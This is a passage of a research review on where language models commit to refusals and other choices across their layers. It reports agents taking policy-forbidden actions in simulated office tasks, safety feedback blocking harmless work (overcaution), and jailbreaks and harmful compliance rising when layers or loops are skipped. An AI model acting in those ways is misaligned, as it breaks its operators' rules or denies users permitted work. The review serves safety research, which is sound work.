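Kompella and Mahajan repeated part of the analysis on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated mixture-of-experts model. It complied with 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English. Gradient times activation again identified a late expert block that writes refusal, in layer 47 (+10.2), and an equally strong attention component that opposes it, this time in layer 40 (−10.2). Direct attribution had given attention almost no role, much as it did with Frank's gate head.

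The experts' response to harm also changed in the same way in both models. For each language and layer, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose use correlated most with harmful content. At layer 11 of Sarvam-30B, English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language. At layer 18 it shared none to two, about as many as expected by chance. They propose that refusal can fail in one language alone because a common harm signal reaches different experts in each language, and safety training may have prepared some of those experts better than others. Their evidence is correlational, and they did not test this explanation by swapping experts between languages.

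Strengthening the writer worked less well in Qwen, where it raised refusals by 24 percentage points, to 59%, and stronger settings garbled the text. Damping the opponent did not measurably raise perplexity, but Kompella and Mahajan do not report how many refusals it restored. They also ran Qwen without reasoning, so only the Sarvam-30B results support the idea that refusal builds up over the generated text.

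### A safety reminder before an agent acts

The second study concerns agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) wrote 192 simulated office tasks for *Jailbreak Context Lingers*. In one, a records clerk at an airline prepares a report on two aircraft defects. The clerk is also asked to mark a cargo-door defect as deferred before the engineer has signed for it, which the written policy forbids. A matched version of each task replaces the forbidden request with a permitted one.

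They saved each task at two points before the disputed action and resumed it twice from each point. One continuation began with a neutral reminder to review the remaining work, and the other with safety feedback asking the agent to check its next actions for harm and missing permissions. Within a pair, everything before these messages was identical, including any adversarial text in the history. Eight open-weight models produced 12,148 usable pairs.

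The same feedback had very different results across models. Qwen3-14B took the forbidden action under both reminders in 85.7% of the risky pairs, compared with 1.0% for Qwen3.6-27B. In 19.3% of the risky pairs, Gemma-3-12B finished the legitimate work safely with the safety feedback but not with the neutral reminder. In 13.1% of the harmless pairs, the safety feedback stopped Mistral-Small-24B from finishing work that it completed under the neutral reminder.

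To locate the effect, Wang and colleagues copied the activation at the last prompt token from the safety run into the neutral run, one layer at a time. If z(N) is the list of scores for every possible next token in the neutral run, and z(N, ℓ) is the same list after a patch at layer ℓ, the effect is

e(ℓ) = 1 − cos(z(N), z(N, ℓ))

An effect of zero means that the two lists point in the same direction. In all eight models, the median effect over 100 pairs was negligible in the early and middle layers and rose sharply near the end:

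| Model | Layers | Peak layer (counting from 0) | Relative depth | Median effect at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 39 | 0.975 | 0.167 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 46 | 0.958 | 0.166 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 31 | 0.969 | 0.132 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64 | 63 | 0.984 | 0.108 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 63 | 0.984 | 0.085 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 31 | 0.969 | 0.052 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 48 | 46 | 0.958 | 0.014 |
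| Mistral-Small-24B | 40 | 39 | 0.975 | 0.005 |

Wang and colleagues call this a "late-commit pattern" and argue that the feedback takes hold of the agent's decision in these layers.

### How much of the pattern the method guarantees

A patch at the last prompt token must have nearly its full effect by the last layer, whatever the model does, so the position of the peak provides very little information. Six models peak at the last layer and the two Gemma models at the one before it. The narrow range of relative depths, from 0.958 to 0.984, mostly reflects how many layers each model has rather than close agreement between models. With layers numbered from zero, the last layer of a 32-layer model is always at 0.969 and that of a 64-layer model at 0.984.

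The height of the peak also mostly reflects the difference between the two runs' scores, rather than commitment. A patch at the last layer replaces almost everything from the neutral run at that position, so its effect is nearly all of that difference. Mistral's peak of 0.005 means that the reminders led to nearly the same scores, whatever the depth at which the model settled its choice. A high peak also doesn't mean that the feedback worked. Safety feedback rescued only 0.5% of risky pairs for Qwen3-14B, which has the highest peak, compared with 8.3% for Mistral, which has the lowest peak and the most spoiled harmless work.

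The cosine makes the rise look later than it is. For small angles, 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2, so a patch that turns the scores halfway towards their final direction registers only a quarter of the final effect. The cosine also changes when the same number is added to every score, which, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

Similar curves appear in tasks unrelated to safety. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) swapped activations between sentences that use the same word in two senses. The swaps shifted the output by an average of 0.34 in early layers, 0.79 in middle layers and 0.97 in late layers.

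That comparison also shows that the curve, which has to rise under this method, can rise early. For ambiguous words, most of the shift was available by the middle layers. The agents' curves stayed almost flat until near the end, which is later than the method or the squaring requires. This long flat stretch is therefore the informative part of the finding, and it needs an explanation.

The model may choose late, but it could also have worked out the implications of the safety feedback much earlier, at the reminder's own tokens. A patch at half depth could miss that earlier work because the reminder comes before the last token, and every layer of the patched run can still read the neutral version of it. If the relevant heads copy the reminder's content only in the late layers, the patch inserts a state that does not yet contain that content. If they copy it repeatedly, they may overwrite what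 the patch inserted.

### Two replies to the depth objection

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that overwriting a state near the output moves the scores more, but they offer two reasons to think this doesn't fully explain the pattern. The first is that activations at the peak layer distinguish between outcomes. They converted the safety and neutral states at that layer into word scores, took the difference, and used its direction to separate rescued pairs from pairs that stayed unsafe, on tasks not used for fitting. The AUROC ranged from 0.557 in Gemma-4-12B to 0.786 in Mistral.

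This shows that the states are related to what the agent goes on to do. It doesn't answer the objection, because at the last layer the converted state is almost the model's output. The word an agent is about to write ought to carry some information about its next action, even if the model chose that action much earlier.

The better reply is to test actions directly, because a patch can move a readout without changing behaviour. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), patching an attention output clearly shifted the readout towards a different language but produced the predicted new answer in only 1 of 80 pairs. Patching the whole residual stream at the same layer produced the predicted answer in 29.

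Wang and colleagues selected pairs in which the agent's first tool calls differed between the two reminders. They patched the neutral run once, during prefill, and checked whether its calls now matched those of the safety run exactly, including every argument. For comparison, they patched at half depth and also added random noise of matched size at the peak layer. Adding up their results for all models gives:

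| Outcome of the original pair | Pairs | Patch at the peak layer | Patch at half depth | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescued by the feedback | 100 | 65 | 36 | 28 |
| Unsafe under both reminders | 117 | 68 | 48 | 41 |
| Harmless work spoiled | 80 | 52 | 29 | 24 |
| All | 297 | 185 (62%) | 113 (38%) | 93 (31%) |

Copying a run's activation onto itself never changed the call, so the late patch has a real effect on actions, and that effect is considerably larger than the effect of noise. But most results for single models are uncertain. The 95% interval for the advantage over noise is entirely above zero in only 4 of the 23 combinations of model and outcome.

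Surprisingly, random noise produced exactly the same tool call as the safety feedback in almost a third of the pairs. Many of these agents were probably close to a tie between two calls, so a small disturbance could change which one they made. Patches at half depth reproduced the call in 38% of pairs by Wang and colleagues' own count, although they write that such patches fail to do so. In the group that was unsafe under both reminders, a matching call may still be unsafe.

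The tool calls refute one version of the objection, that late patches change the scores without affecting what the agent does. They do not refute the main version, because a patch at the last layer should change the action most often whether the model chose at layer 10 or at layer 38. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues concede that a further comparison, between runs with and without the adversarial text, does not rule out every explanation based on the late residual stream.

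The weak result at half depth is more informative than the strong one at the last layer. A patch halfway up can affect the first word of the answer and everything that later tokens read from that position in the upper half of the network, while a patch at the last layer has far fewer ways to affect the answer. Yet the half-depth patch did little better than noise, which suggests that the last position did not yet hold a usable version of the feedback's effect, or that later layers replaced it.

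### How a choice can form midway and appear late

In simple arithmetic, a model works out the answer about halfway through its layers and writes it later. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, gave the base version of Llama-3-8B three-digit sums and copied the activation at the last token from one sum to another. The copy never transferred the first sum's answer up to layer 16 of 32, but always did from layer 17 onwards. Switching off all attention from layer 18 upwards left accuracy at 99.9% or more, so by then the last position held all the information needed from the problem.

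This is the same kind of patch that Wang and colleagues used, and here its effect jumps at a relative depth of 0.53, so the method can detect an answer that reaches the last position midway. The answer could still be changed after the problem had stopped influencing it. At layers 24 to 26, Yan could replace one digit with another by editing the activation, and the model gave the altered sum, which shows that the later layers still acted on whatever state they received.

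Sarvam-30B may handle refusal in a similar way. Suppose that the middle layers set a harm signal c, in a direction that has no effect of its own on refusal words. In the last layer, the experts add 10c to the refusal score and attention subtracts 9:

final score = 10c − 9

With c = 0.8, the score is −1 and the model complies. Raising c to 1.0 in the middle layers gives +1, so the model refuses. Halving the attention term instead gives 8 − 4.5 = 3.5, and the model also refuses. Direct attribution would assign the whole score to the last layer and none to the middle layers, although c alone determines which requests this model refuses. "Decided midway" therefore correctly describes where requests come to differ, and "written late" describes where the refusal words gain their score. Neither description implies that the outcome is fixed after the middle layers, since halving the attention term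 in the last layer reverses it.

For the tool agents, the evidence supports only the late half of this account. To test the other half, researchers could patch the reminder's tokens at each layer and find where patching stops affecting the tool call. If the effect stopped midway through the layers, the last position would already hold the information it needs from the reminder, as in Yan's sums, and the late peak would mostly reflect the last layers writing the outcome. If patching still affected the call near the last layer, information from the reminder would still be reaching the last position just before the agent acts.

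## Whether later layers correct an earlier choice of rhyme or fact

Jacopin's claim that no later layer reverses a model's choice builds on Anthropic's 2025 work on how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude ended the line with "habit" much more often and changed the words leading up to it.

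Claude therefore chose the rhyme several tokens before writing it, at least in some poems. Maar, Paperno and colleagues point out in *What's the plan?* (2026) that the evidence is a few examples from a single closed model. Choosing a word several tokens ahead is also different from settling on it in an early layer. The experiment did not test whether later layers could have changed the rhyme, although the researchers did change it by intervening.

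Jacopin looked for irreversible commitment, which the paper calls prolepsis, within the layers of two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

### Injecting a rhyme at the last token

Anthropic found its features with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that imitates a model's feed-forward blocks using many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. Jacopin used public transcoders for the two open models.

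In the main example, the third line of a poem ends in "about" and the fourth stops after "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for words that rhyme with "out", injected a feature for "around", and repeated this at each token of the prompt. The probability of "around" as the next word stayed near 0.00000005 at 31 positions but rose to 0.457 at the last position.

The intervention could produce this spike even if the model made no decision at that token. Jacopin chose each feature because it writes a vector similar to Gemma's own vector for the word, which Gemma also uses to score that word at the output. The injection covered only the last four layers, 22 to 25. At the final token, it therefore raised the score of "around" almost directly, whereas at any other token the signal had only a few layers in which to reach the final position. With a more detailed transcoder,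 Jacopin's best result was a probability of 0.522 for "black", from a feature in layer 25, after which no layer remained to carry out or correct a plan.

Injecting a new rhyme rarely made the injected word likely. Jacopin tried 136 combinations of prompt and new rhyme in Gemma. The probability of the injected word peaked at the last token in 70% of them, but it exceeded 0.1 in only nine and stayed below one in a million in 98. In a separate test, Jacopin replaced the whole activation at the last token with one from a prompt with a different rhyme. If the last token held the model's choice, we would expect this to produce the other rhyme. It never did, although it weakened the original word.

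In July 2026, Jacopin revised the paper and withdrew part of the comparison with Claude. In the first version, Jacopin had called the last prompt token the "planning site", but Claude's planning site was the line break, and later experiments showed that the same intervention has no effect at the line break in Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.2 1B. Jacopin had also claimed that a model with 16 layers can search for a rhyme but that committing to one takes more layers. The revision presents this only as a hypothesis, which rests on a comparison of two models that also differ in training data and design.

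### Most open models look back for the rhyme

Jacopin originally presented transcoders as necessary for observing rhyme planning, because six other methods had failed. Maar and colleagues showed that a much simpler method works. They steered at a single token, using the difference between the average activations for two rhymes. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For example, it led Gemma 2 9B to continue "Soaring above" with "bathed in a golden light" instead of "where true joy will sing". Jacopin's revised paper limits the claim to the six methods tested.

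Steering at the line break, where Claude's features were active, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The other models seem to attend back to the rhyming word when the rhyme is due. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) traced this process in Qwen-3 models. The models wrote most of the second line with little planning. Near its end, features that mark the approaching end of the line directed attention back to the first line, and information about the rhyme sound moved from there to the second.

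Hanna and Ameisen say that a plan must cause the later word and shape the words before it so that they lead up to it. The largest Qwen-3 model they studied in detail, with 14 billion parameters, met both conditions over a short distance. When it was asked to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", its features represented "accountant" before it wrote "an", and suppressing such features made it choose "an" less often. In couplets, steering could change the rhyme, but the steered lines did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original lines did.

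Maar and colleagues are more positive about whether models prepare for a rhyme. They took second lines that models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the models fill in the ending again. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. The two studies measured preparation differently, and Hanna and Ameisen also found that steering changed the words before the rhyme, so the two groups disagree mainly about how well those words suit the rhyme.

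In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) traced the rhyme through the layers by patching one token at a time. In Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, patching the rhyming word changed the rhyme in the early layers but stopped doing so near layer 30. At about the same depth, patching the line break began to change the rhyme, and at layer 33 it did so in 63% of samples. The information had moved from the rhyming word to the line break, so patching only the rhyming word would have wrongly suggested that the rhyme was fixed by layer 30.

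In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, probes could predict the coming rhyme at the line break, but patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer. The models still relied on the rhyming word.

### The heads and layers said to hold the choice

Jacopin looked for the heads that carry information about the rhyme by measuring how the intervention changed attention in each of Gemma's 208 heads. Head 5 in layer 21 (L21.H5) changed most, with its attention from the last position to the rhyming word falling from 0.316 to 0.270. Jacopin describes a "push-pull" in which some heads respond less to the natural rhyme while others respond more to the injected one.

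The order of the layers rules out the second half of that account. The three heads that changed most are in layers 17, 20 and 21, but the injection began at layer 22, so their changes must come from the suppression of the old rhyme, which began at layer 16. Frank had to drop a supposed amplifier head in the same model for a similar reason. Jacopin also reports a very small change in L21.H5 from the injection alone, which should be impossible if the layer labels are right. Jacopin did not remove or patch L21.H5, so it is unclear whether the rhyme depends on it.

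Maar and colleagues have better evidence that a few attention heads can carry information about a rhyme. In Gemma 2 9B, they set the activations of two heads to the values those heads have under steering, without steering the rest of the model. In four examples, this reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the next word. The two heads are in layers 30 and 31 of 42, and they contributed mostly towards the end of the line.

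Jacopin also skipped groups of layers while Gemma 2 2B completed ten couplets:

| Layers skipped (of 0–25) | Couplets that rhymed |
|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 |
| 5–9 | 7 of 10 |
| 22–25 | 0 of 10 |
| 24–25 | 8 of 10 |

Jacopin takes the third row as evidence that layers 22 to 25 are necessary for commitment. But the intact model rhymed only twice, and a model with a true rate of 20% would produce no rhymes in ten attempts about 11% of the time. The contrast between the last two rows is much clearer. It suggests that the rhyme depends heavily on layers 22 and 23, at a relative depth of about 0.85 to 0.88, and so isn't settled early.

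The last row is stronger evidence against irrevocability. The model usually rhymed when layers 24 and 25 were skipped, but usually did not when they ran. Jacopin attributes this to a competing process that refines the output, but if later layers usually turn a rhyme into something else, they change the outcome. Ten couplets are too few to measure how often this happens, and skipping layers can disturb a model in other ways, which is also a problem for layer-skipping tests of refusal.

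### A contradictory push after the supposed commitment

Jacopin tested irrevocability directly by setting two rhymes against each other. The first push was the one already described, towards "around" from layer 22. The second was a push towards "back" at the same token, but only in layers 23 to 25. If x is the gap between the logits of the two words, then

x = ln[P("around") / P("back")]

The last column below applies this formula to Jacopin's probabilities:

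| Strength of the "back" push | P("around") | P("back") | Gap x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.457 | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 20.2 |
| 5 | 0.472 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 17.7 |
| 10 | 0.486 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 15.2 |
| 15 | 0.499 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 12.9 |
| 20 | 0.509 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.5 |

The gap between "around" and "back" shrank by about 2.4 for every five units of strength, with no sign of resistance, and the strongest push toward "back" closed nearly half of it. If the trend continued, the two words would be equally likely at a strength of about 42, though a push that large might well disturb the model in other ways. Jacopin concludes that the commitment is irrevocable, because "around" became slightly more likely and "back" remained negligible even when its push was twice as strong, but these numbers are no evidence that the choice was locked.

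The design also favours "around" because the push for it continued past layer 22 through layers 23 to 25, reinforcing the choice that the second push was meant to overturn. Without a run that pushes only for "back" in those three layers, it is hard to know whether that push could have succeeded. Jacopin also notes that L21.H5 did not respond to the contradictory push, but a head in layer 21 cannot respond to a change that starts in layer 23.

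A better test would let the model choose a rhyme without any injection, then intervene at successive layers to try to change that choice. The intervention would be one already known to work when there is no competing choice.

### When changing the subject stops changing the fact

To test factual recall, Jacopin used 89 pairs of prompts that Llama 3.2 1B answered correctly. He replaced activations in one prompt with those from the subject of the other, four layers at a time. This changed 22.5% of answers at layers 0 to 3, 17.6% at layers 8 to 11, and none of 596 at layers 12 to 15. Jacopin concludes that the factual decision is irrevocable by layer 12.

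Layer 12 of 16 is not early, at a relative depth of 0.75, and the patch was nearly as effective in the third quarter of the layers as in the first. The result supports input independence, meaning that from layer 12 the model no longer depends on the subject's tokens. The information may have moved to another position, as with the rhyme in Gemma 3 27B, and a patch there could still change the answer, as Yan found with sums.

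Another of Jacopin's experiments suggests that factual answers remain changeable. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the difference between the activations for France and Germany changed the answer from "Paris" to "Berlin" with a probability of 39.3%, and Jacopin reports that this worked at any layer. Smaller additions mostly disappeared within one or two layers. Later layers thus seem to protect a factual answer against small changes to the activations, but a large enough change can still overturn it.

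### How much deep layers revise in general

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, provide a way to test Jacopin's alternative explanation, that transformers seldom reverse what is already strong in the residual stream. Using the notation from the start, they compared what each layer adds with what was there before:

c(ℓ) = cosine similarity between a(ℓ) + m(ℓ) and h(ℓ−1)

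A positive value means the layer strengthens what the residual stream already contains, a negative value means it erases some of that content, and a value near zero means it adds something new. In Llama-3.1-70B, most layers in the first half erased existing content. Around the middle, the values turned positive and the layers' contributions became smaller relative to the residual stream. The contributions grew again in the last few layers.

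This fits Jacopin's explanation for the second half of the model's layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) cites many earlier studies that also found redundant layers or small, incremental updates, and *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that models underuse their layers across sizes and training methods. If late layers mostly strengthen what they receive, an answer can stay the same through many layers without any heads dedicated to preserving it.

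Refining a prediction can still change which word is most likely. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a single late layer barely changed what the layers after it computed, but changed the next-word probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. Most of these measurements come from ten maths problems, so results on other tasks may differ.

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens to find the top-ranked token at each layer of four older models, then checked whether it still ranked first in the final output. In the two models they show in detail, when the first layer's top token was one of the ten most common, the model replaced it about 80% of the time. Rarer first-layer tokens were almost always replaced. Top tokens from later layers were replaced less often.

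Transformers do reverse early predictions, but a first-layer guess of "the" is hardly a decision. Some of these guesses may come from the lens rather than the model, because the lens's training rewards common words when a layer contains little information. Gupta and colleagues ran checks to address this.

Their multiple-choice test is closer to a real decision. The valid options rose to the top of the ranking in the first half of the layers, and the leading option kept changing in the second half. The detailed example uses Pythia-6.9B, an older model that does poorly on such questions, so some of the switching may be due to a lack of knowledge. Still, in this case the model narrows its answer to a few candidates midway and picks one of them later.

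### What carries over to refusal

The most useful result for refusal comes from Csordás and colleagues, who tested Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic and two-step factual questions. They replaced the activation of one prompt token at a time with an uninformative average, and this stopped having much effect on the answer at around the middle layer. Reblitz-Richardson found a similar halfway point for refusal in the same model, where removing harmful content stopped lowering the refusal signal between layers 14 and 16. That point may therefore reflect how the model processes any prompt, rather than how it refuses. Running the same test on OLMo-3-7B would help to explain why removing harmful content still affected its refusal signal at layer 16. If replacing tokens in arithmetic problems also kept affecting OLMo's answers until later layers, the difference between the two models would not be specific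 to refusal.

Maskey and colleagues patched late heads one at a time, found weak effects, and inferred that many heads share the decision to refuse. Ma and Rui found a similar pattern for rhyme in Gemma 3 27B. Patching any single head at the line break had no measurable effect, and patching the top three together did almost nothing, but patching the top five changed the rhyme in 46% of samples. A group as small as five heads could therefore produce the weak effects that Maskey and colleagues found.

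The layer numbers and the claim of irrevocability do not carry over to refusal. Jacopin studied base models, which are not trained to refuse, on two tasks that mainly require retrieving a word. A rhyme is a single word that the model needs several tokens later, while a refusal is a type of response that usually begins with the first token. Jacopin suggests that a model that commits irrevocably at early layers would be harder to redirect, which would matter for safety. But that warning depends mostly on the contradictory push, which did not show that the choice was irrevocable even for rhymes.

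## What happens to refusal when layers are skipped or repeated fewer times

The most direct test of early commitment is to remove later computation. If a model has fixed its refusal by its middle layers, it should still refuse when some later layers are skipped, which is the late-layer independence defined at the start. Jacopin tried this approach on rhymes, but with only ten couplets. Two studies from October 2026 applied it to refusal on a larger scale. One examined versions of Llama-3-8B that skip layers, and the other took models that repeat a block of layers and ran them with fewer repetitions. In both, the shortened models gave more harmful answers, even though probes could still detect the harm in their activations. But many refusals remained, and a shortened model can fail for reasons unrelated to when the full model decides.

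### Jailbreaks succeed when late layers are skipped

Some systems save computation by skipping layers for tokens that don't seem to need them. A small added network, called the router, makes this choice for each token at each layer. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) tested two such versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. FlexiDepth can skip whole layers, but only layers 17 to 32, so the first half of the model always runs in full. DiffSkip skips only feed-forward blocks.

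The full model gave harmful responses to 8.33% of harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a collection that includes jailbreaks, compared with 41.67% for FlexiDepth and 31.25% for DiffSkip. DiffSkip's figure is hard to interpret because about 92% of its answers got stuck repeating themselves, compared with only about 4% of FlexiDepth's. FlexiDepth also solved 65.66% of GSM8K's grade-school maths problems, compared with 70.36% for the full model, so a general breakdown does not explain its harmful answers.

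How much FlexiDepth lost depended heavily on the kind of request:

| Harmful requests | Full model, harmful responses | FlexiDepth, harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 0.32% | 1.60% |
| HarmBench | 3.77% | 11.95% |
| WildJailbreak | 8.33% | 41.67% |
| JailbreakBench attacks | 4.50% | 41.00% |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | 9.00% | 55.44% |

The first two sets contain plain requests, and FlexiDepth still handled most of them safely. This fits early commitment, although the push towards refusal may be strong enough on plain requests to survive some loss in the later layers. With jailbreaks, however, the second half of Llama-3-8B evidently helps to stop many disguised requests, so the model cannot have committed on those by the middle of the network.

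### Late layers matter most while the model reads the prompt

Li and Harris then made FlexiDepth run the layers it would have skipped, during prefill, during decoding or during both. They also measured refusals of harmless requests from XSTest, which resemble harmful ones:

| Skipped layers restored during | Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | Harmful responses, HarmBench | Harmless requests refused |
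|---|---|---|---|
| Neither phase | 41.67% | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Prefill | 9.6% | 5.0% | 27.6% |
| Decoding | 36.4% | 13.2% | 4.8% |
| Both phases | 7.6% | 5.0% | 7.2% |

Most of the safety on WildJailbreak therefore depends on how the model processes the prompt. The 41.67% probably comes from a different sample, since it fits 40 of 96 prompts while the other three WildJailbreak figures fit a sample of 250, but this doesn't affect the gap between 9.6% and 36.4%. Restoring prefill alone also more than doubled the refusals of harmless requests, so part of the improvement came from the model becoming more likely to refuse any request. With both phases restored, the model rarely complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones.

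In these results, the model decides early in the sense that it largely settles whether to refuse before it writes its first word, but it needs layers from the second half of the stack to do so.

Li and Harris restored one layer at a time to see which layers matter. With no layer restored, FlexiDepth gave harmful responses to 50.0% of the WildJailbreak prompts in this test. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 during prefill cut this to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 gave 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 changed nothing. Restoring layer 18 only during decoding also had no effect. The sample may be small, since all of these percentages match whole numbers of prompts out of 32. A layer can also look unimportant in this test because the router rarely skipped it.

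Layers 18 and 20 have relative depths of 0.56 and 0.63. In the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, Reblitz-Richardson found that removing harmful content no longer lowered the refusal signal at layer 16. These results are compatible, because by layer 16 the model may have extracted the relevant information from the request but not yet turned it into a response. Refusal would then no longer depend on the input but would still depend on the later layers. However, nobody has run both tests on the same model and prompts. Li and Harris also restored layers at every prompt token, so some of the effect could come from the request's own tokens.

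### Recognising harm without refusing

A probe at layer 16 distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946. But 62 of 200 harmful prompts had a positive harm score at layer 20 and still received a harmful answer. Detection had succeeded for these prompts, so the failure occurred in routing or later.

In two examples, skipping a single later layer changed the model's response from refusal to compliance. One prompt asked for a fake news report about a government disaster, and the model wrote it only when layer 21 was skipped during prefill. The other asked for an exposé based on unverified online claims, and the model complied only when layer 20 was skipped. In both cases, the probe at layer 16 had already scored the prompt as clearly harmful.

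Reversals between refusing and answering were rare. Li and Harris counted only cases where two automated evaluators agreed. Skipping one later layer turned six refusals into harmful answers, and running a missing layer turned one harmful answer into a refusal. Another 170 refusals did not change. Skipping one late layer therefore usually leaves a refusal unchanged, and the exceptions may be prompts the model was close to answering anyway.

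Li and Harris also copied the last-token activation at layer 16 from a harmful request, which asked how to exploit authentication vulnerabilities, into a harmless one, which asked how to find and repair them. The model began by saying that it was "not capable of providing tutorials", but then explained how to repair the vulnerabilities. A random replacement of the same size did not produce this opening. In this one pair, the activation at half depth was enough to make the model start with a refusal, but the model still answered the request.

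### Running the same layers fewer times

Recurrent-depth models offer a cleaner way to shorten the computation. Instead of many different layers, they apply one block of layers several times. Each pass is a loop. If h(k) is the state after k loops, x the input and f the repeated block, then

h(k+1) = f(h(k), x)

After the chosen number of loops, the output step turns the state into word scores. Whoever runs the model can save time and money by choosing fewer loops, without changing any weights.

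*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* examines two families of such models. Ouro normally runs its whole stack of layers four times. The 1.4-billion-parameter version has 24 layers, so a full run makes 96 layer passes. Huginn-0125 repeats only its middle section, and its developers trained it with 32 repetitions on average.

The researchers gave the models 260 harmful and 200 harmless prompts and calculated the refusal gap:

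D = P(refuse | harmful) − P(refuse | harmless)

A model that refuses exactly the harmful requests scores 1, while a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. They also measured harmful compliance, the share of harmful prompts that received real help. These are the results for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a version with extra training in reasoning:

| Loops | Harmful requests refused | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance | GSM8K accuracy | Harm probe AUROC |
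|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.306 | 0.133 | 0.622 | 0.308 | 0.967 |
| 2 | 0.705 | 0.644 | 0.205 | 0.692 | 0.987 |
| 3 | 0.857 | 0.785 | 0.054 | 0.792 | 0.988 |
| 4 | 0.873 | 0.827 | 0.038 | 0.775 | 0.986 |

With two loops instead of four, the model keeps 89% of its maths accuracy but complies with harmful requests 5.3 times as often. Harm detection barely changes, even with one loop.

The word "removes" in the study's title is too strong for the two-loop result. With half its usual computation, the model still refuses about 70% of harmful requests and keeps 78% of its refusal gap. The larger Ouro-2.6B-Thinking loses even less at two loops. Its gap falls from 0.834 to 0.801, and its harmful compliance rises from 0.035 to 0.054. Compliance jumps only at one loop, to 0.344. The larger model therefore has most of its refusals in place by half depth, while the smaller one needs a third loop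 to reach a similar level.

### Separating lost refusals from broken text

A model with too little computation may write nonsense that stays on topic and never refuses. An automated judge can mistake this for help with a harmful request. The researchers therefore scored only answers in which no more than 25% of three-word sequences repeated earlier ones and no more than 2% of neighbouring word pairs were the same word twice.

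At two loops, 99.2% of Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's answers to harmful prompts passed the filter. At one loop, only 98 of 260 did, so the table's first row describes a minority of the model's output at that setting. The filter did not create the fall in the refusal gap between four loops and one, which would have been larger without it (0.863 instead of 0.694).

The researchers also checked the result in four ways, three of which handled output length differently. The first let the model generate text up to a fixed length, the second cut off its reasoning after a set budget and made it answer, and the third shortened each prompt's answers to the same length at every number of loops. Before filtering, these three measurements differed by at most 0.035 at two or more loops and by up to 0.156 at one loop.

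The fourth measure used no generated text and instead compared the probability of a fixed sentence that begins to comply with that of a fixed refusal. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking gave the complying sentence the higher probability on 40.5% of harmful prompts at four loops and 77.0% at one loop. For harmless prompts, the share rose only from 76.0% to 78.0%. Ouro-1.4B also shifted towards compliance on harmful prompts relative to harmless ones, but Ouro-2.6B-Thinking did not, so the evidence for this largest model comes only from its written answers.

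### A refusal direction that is not yet in place

According to the study, the model does not refuse after one loop, even though harm is already readable, because its early state does not yet express the harm along the direction that produces refusals. The researchers computed a refusal direction after each loop and compared it with the one at full depth. After one loop, the cosine similarity was 0.412 in Ouro-1.4B, 0.486 in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and 0.842 in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, whose direction was closest to its full-depth one, also kept the most refusal, though three models are too few to establish a rule.

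Removing the direction at full depth tests this explanation. It cut Ouro-1.4B's refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 13%. In the other two models, refusals fell only from 98% to 75% and from 95% to 89%, so these models can still refuse most harmful requests without the direction.

The reverse test added the full-depth direction at one loop. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, refusals rose from 32% to 91% on harmful prompts and from 49% to 69% on harmless ones. This raised the refusal gap from −0.17 to 0.22, while a random direction of the same length raised it only to −0.05. In the other two models, adding the direction raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests by similar amounts, so the gap hardly improved. The direction clearly influences refusal, but no model showed a strong result on both tests.

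The explanation also fits the results at one loop better than those at two. At two loops, the direction in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking already had a cosine similarity of 0.910 with its final form, but harmful compliance was still five times the full-depth rate. Something else must change in the last two loops, such as the strength of the signal.

### More loops do not always make a model safer

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, introduced Ouro and were the first to report that its answers became less harmful with more loops. They attributed this to a better separation of harmful and harmless prompts, visible in a plot of the main directions of variation in the activations. The probe results suggest instead that the activations already separated the two kinds of prompt after one loop, but not yet along the directions that dominate such a plot.

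Zhu and colleagues also found that later loops change answers on tasks unrelated to safety. When they asked Ouro-1.4B whether pairs of questions meant the same thing, only 36.1% of its answers after two loops matched its answers after four. Random guessing between the two possible answers would give about 50% agreement, so the later loops seem to have shifted many answers in the same direction.

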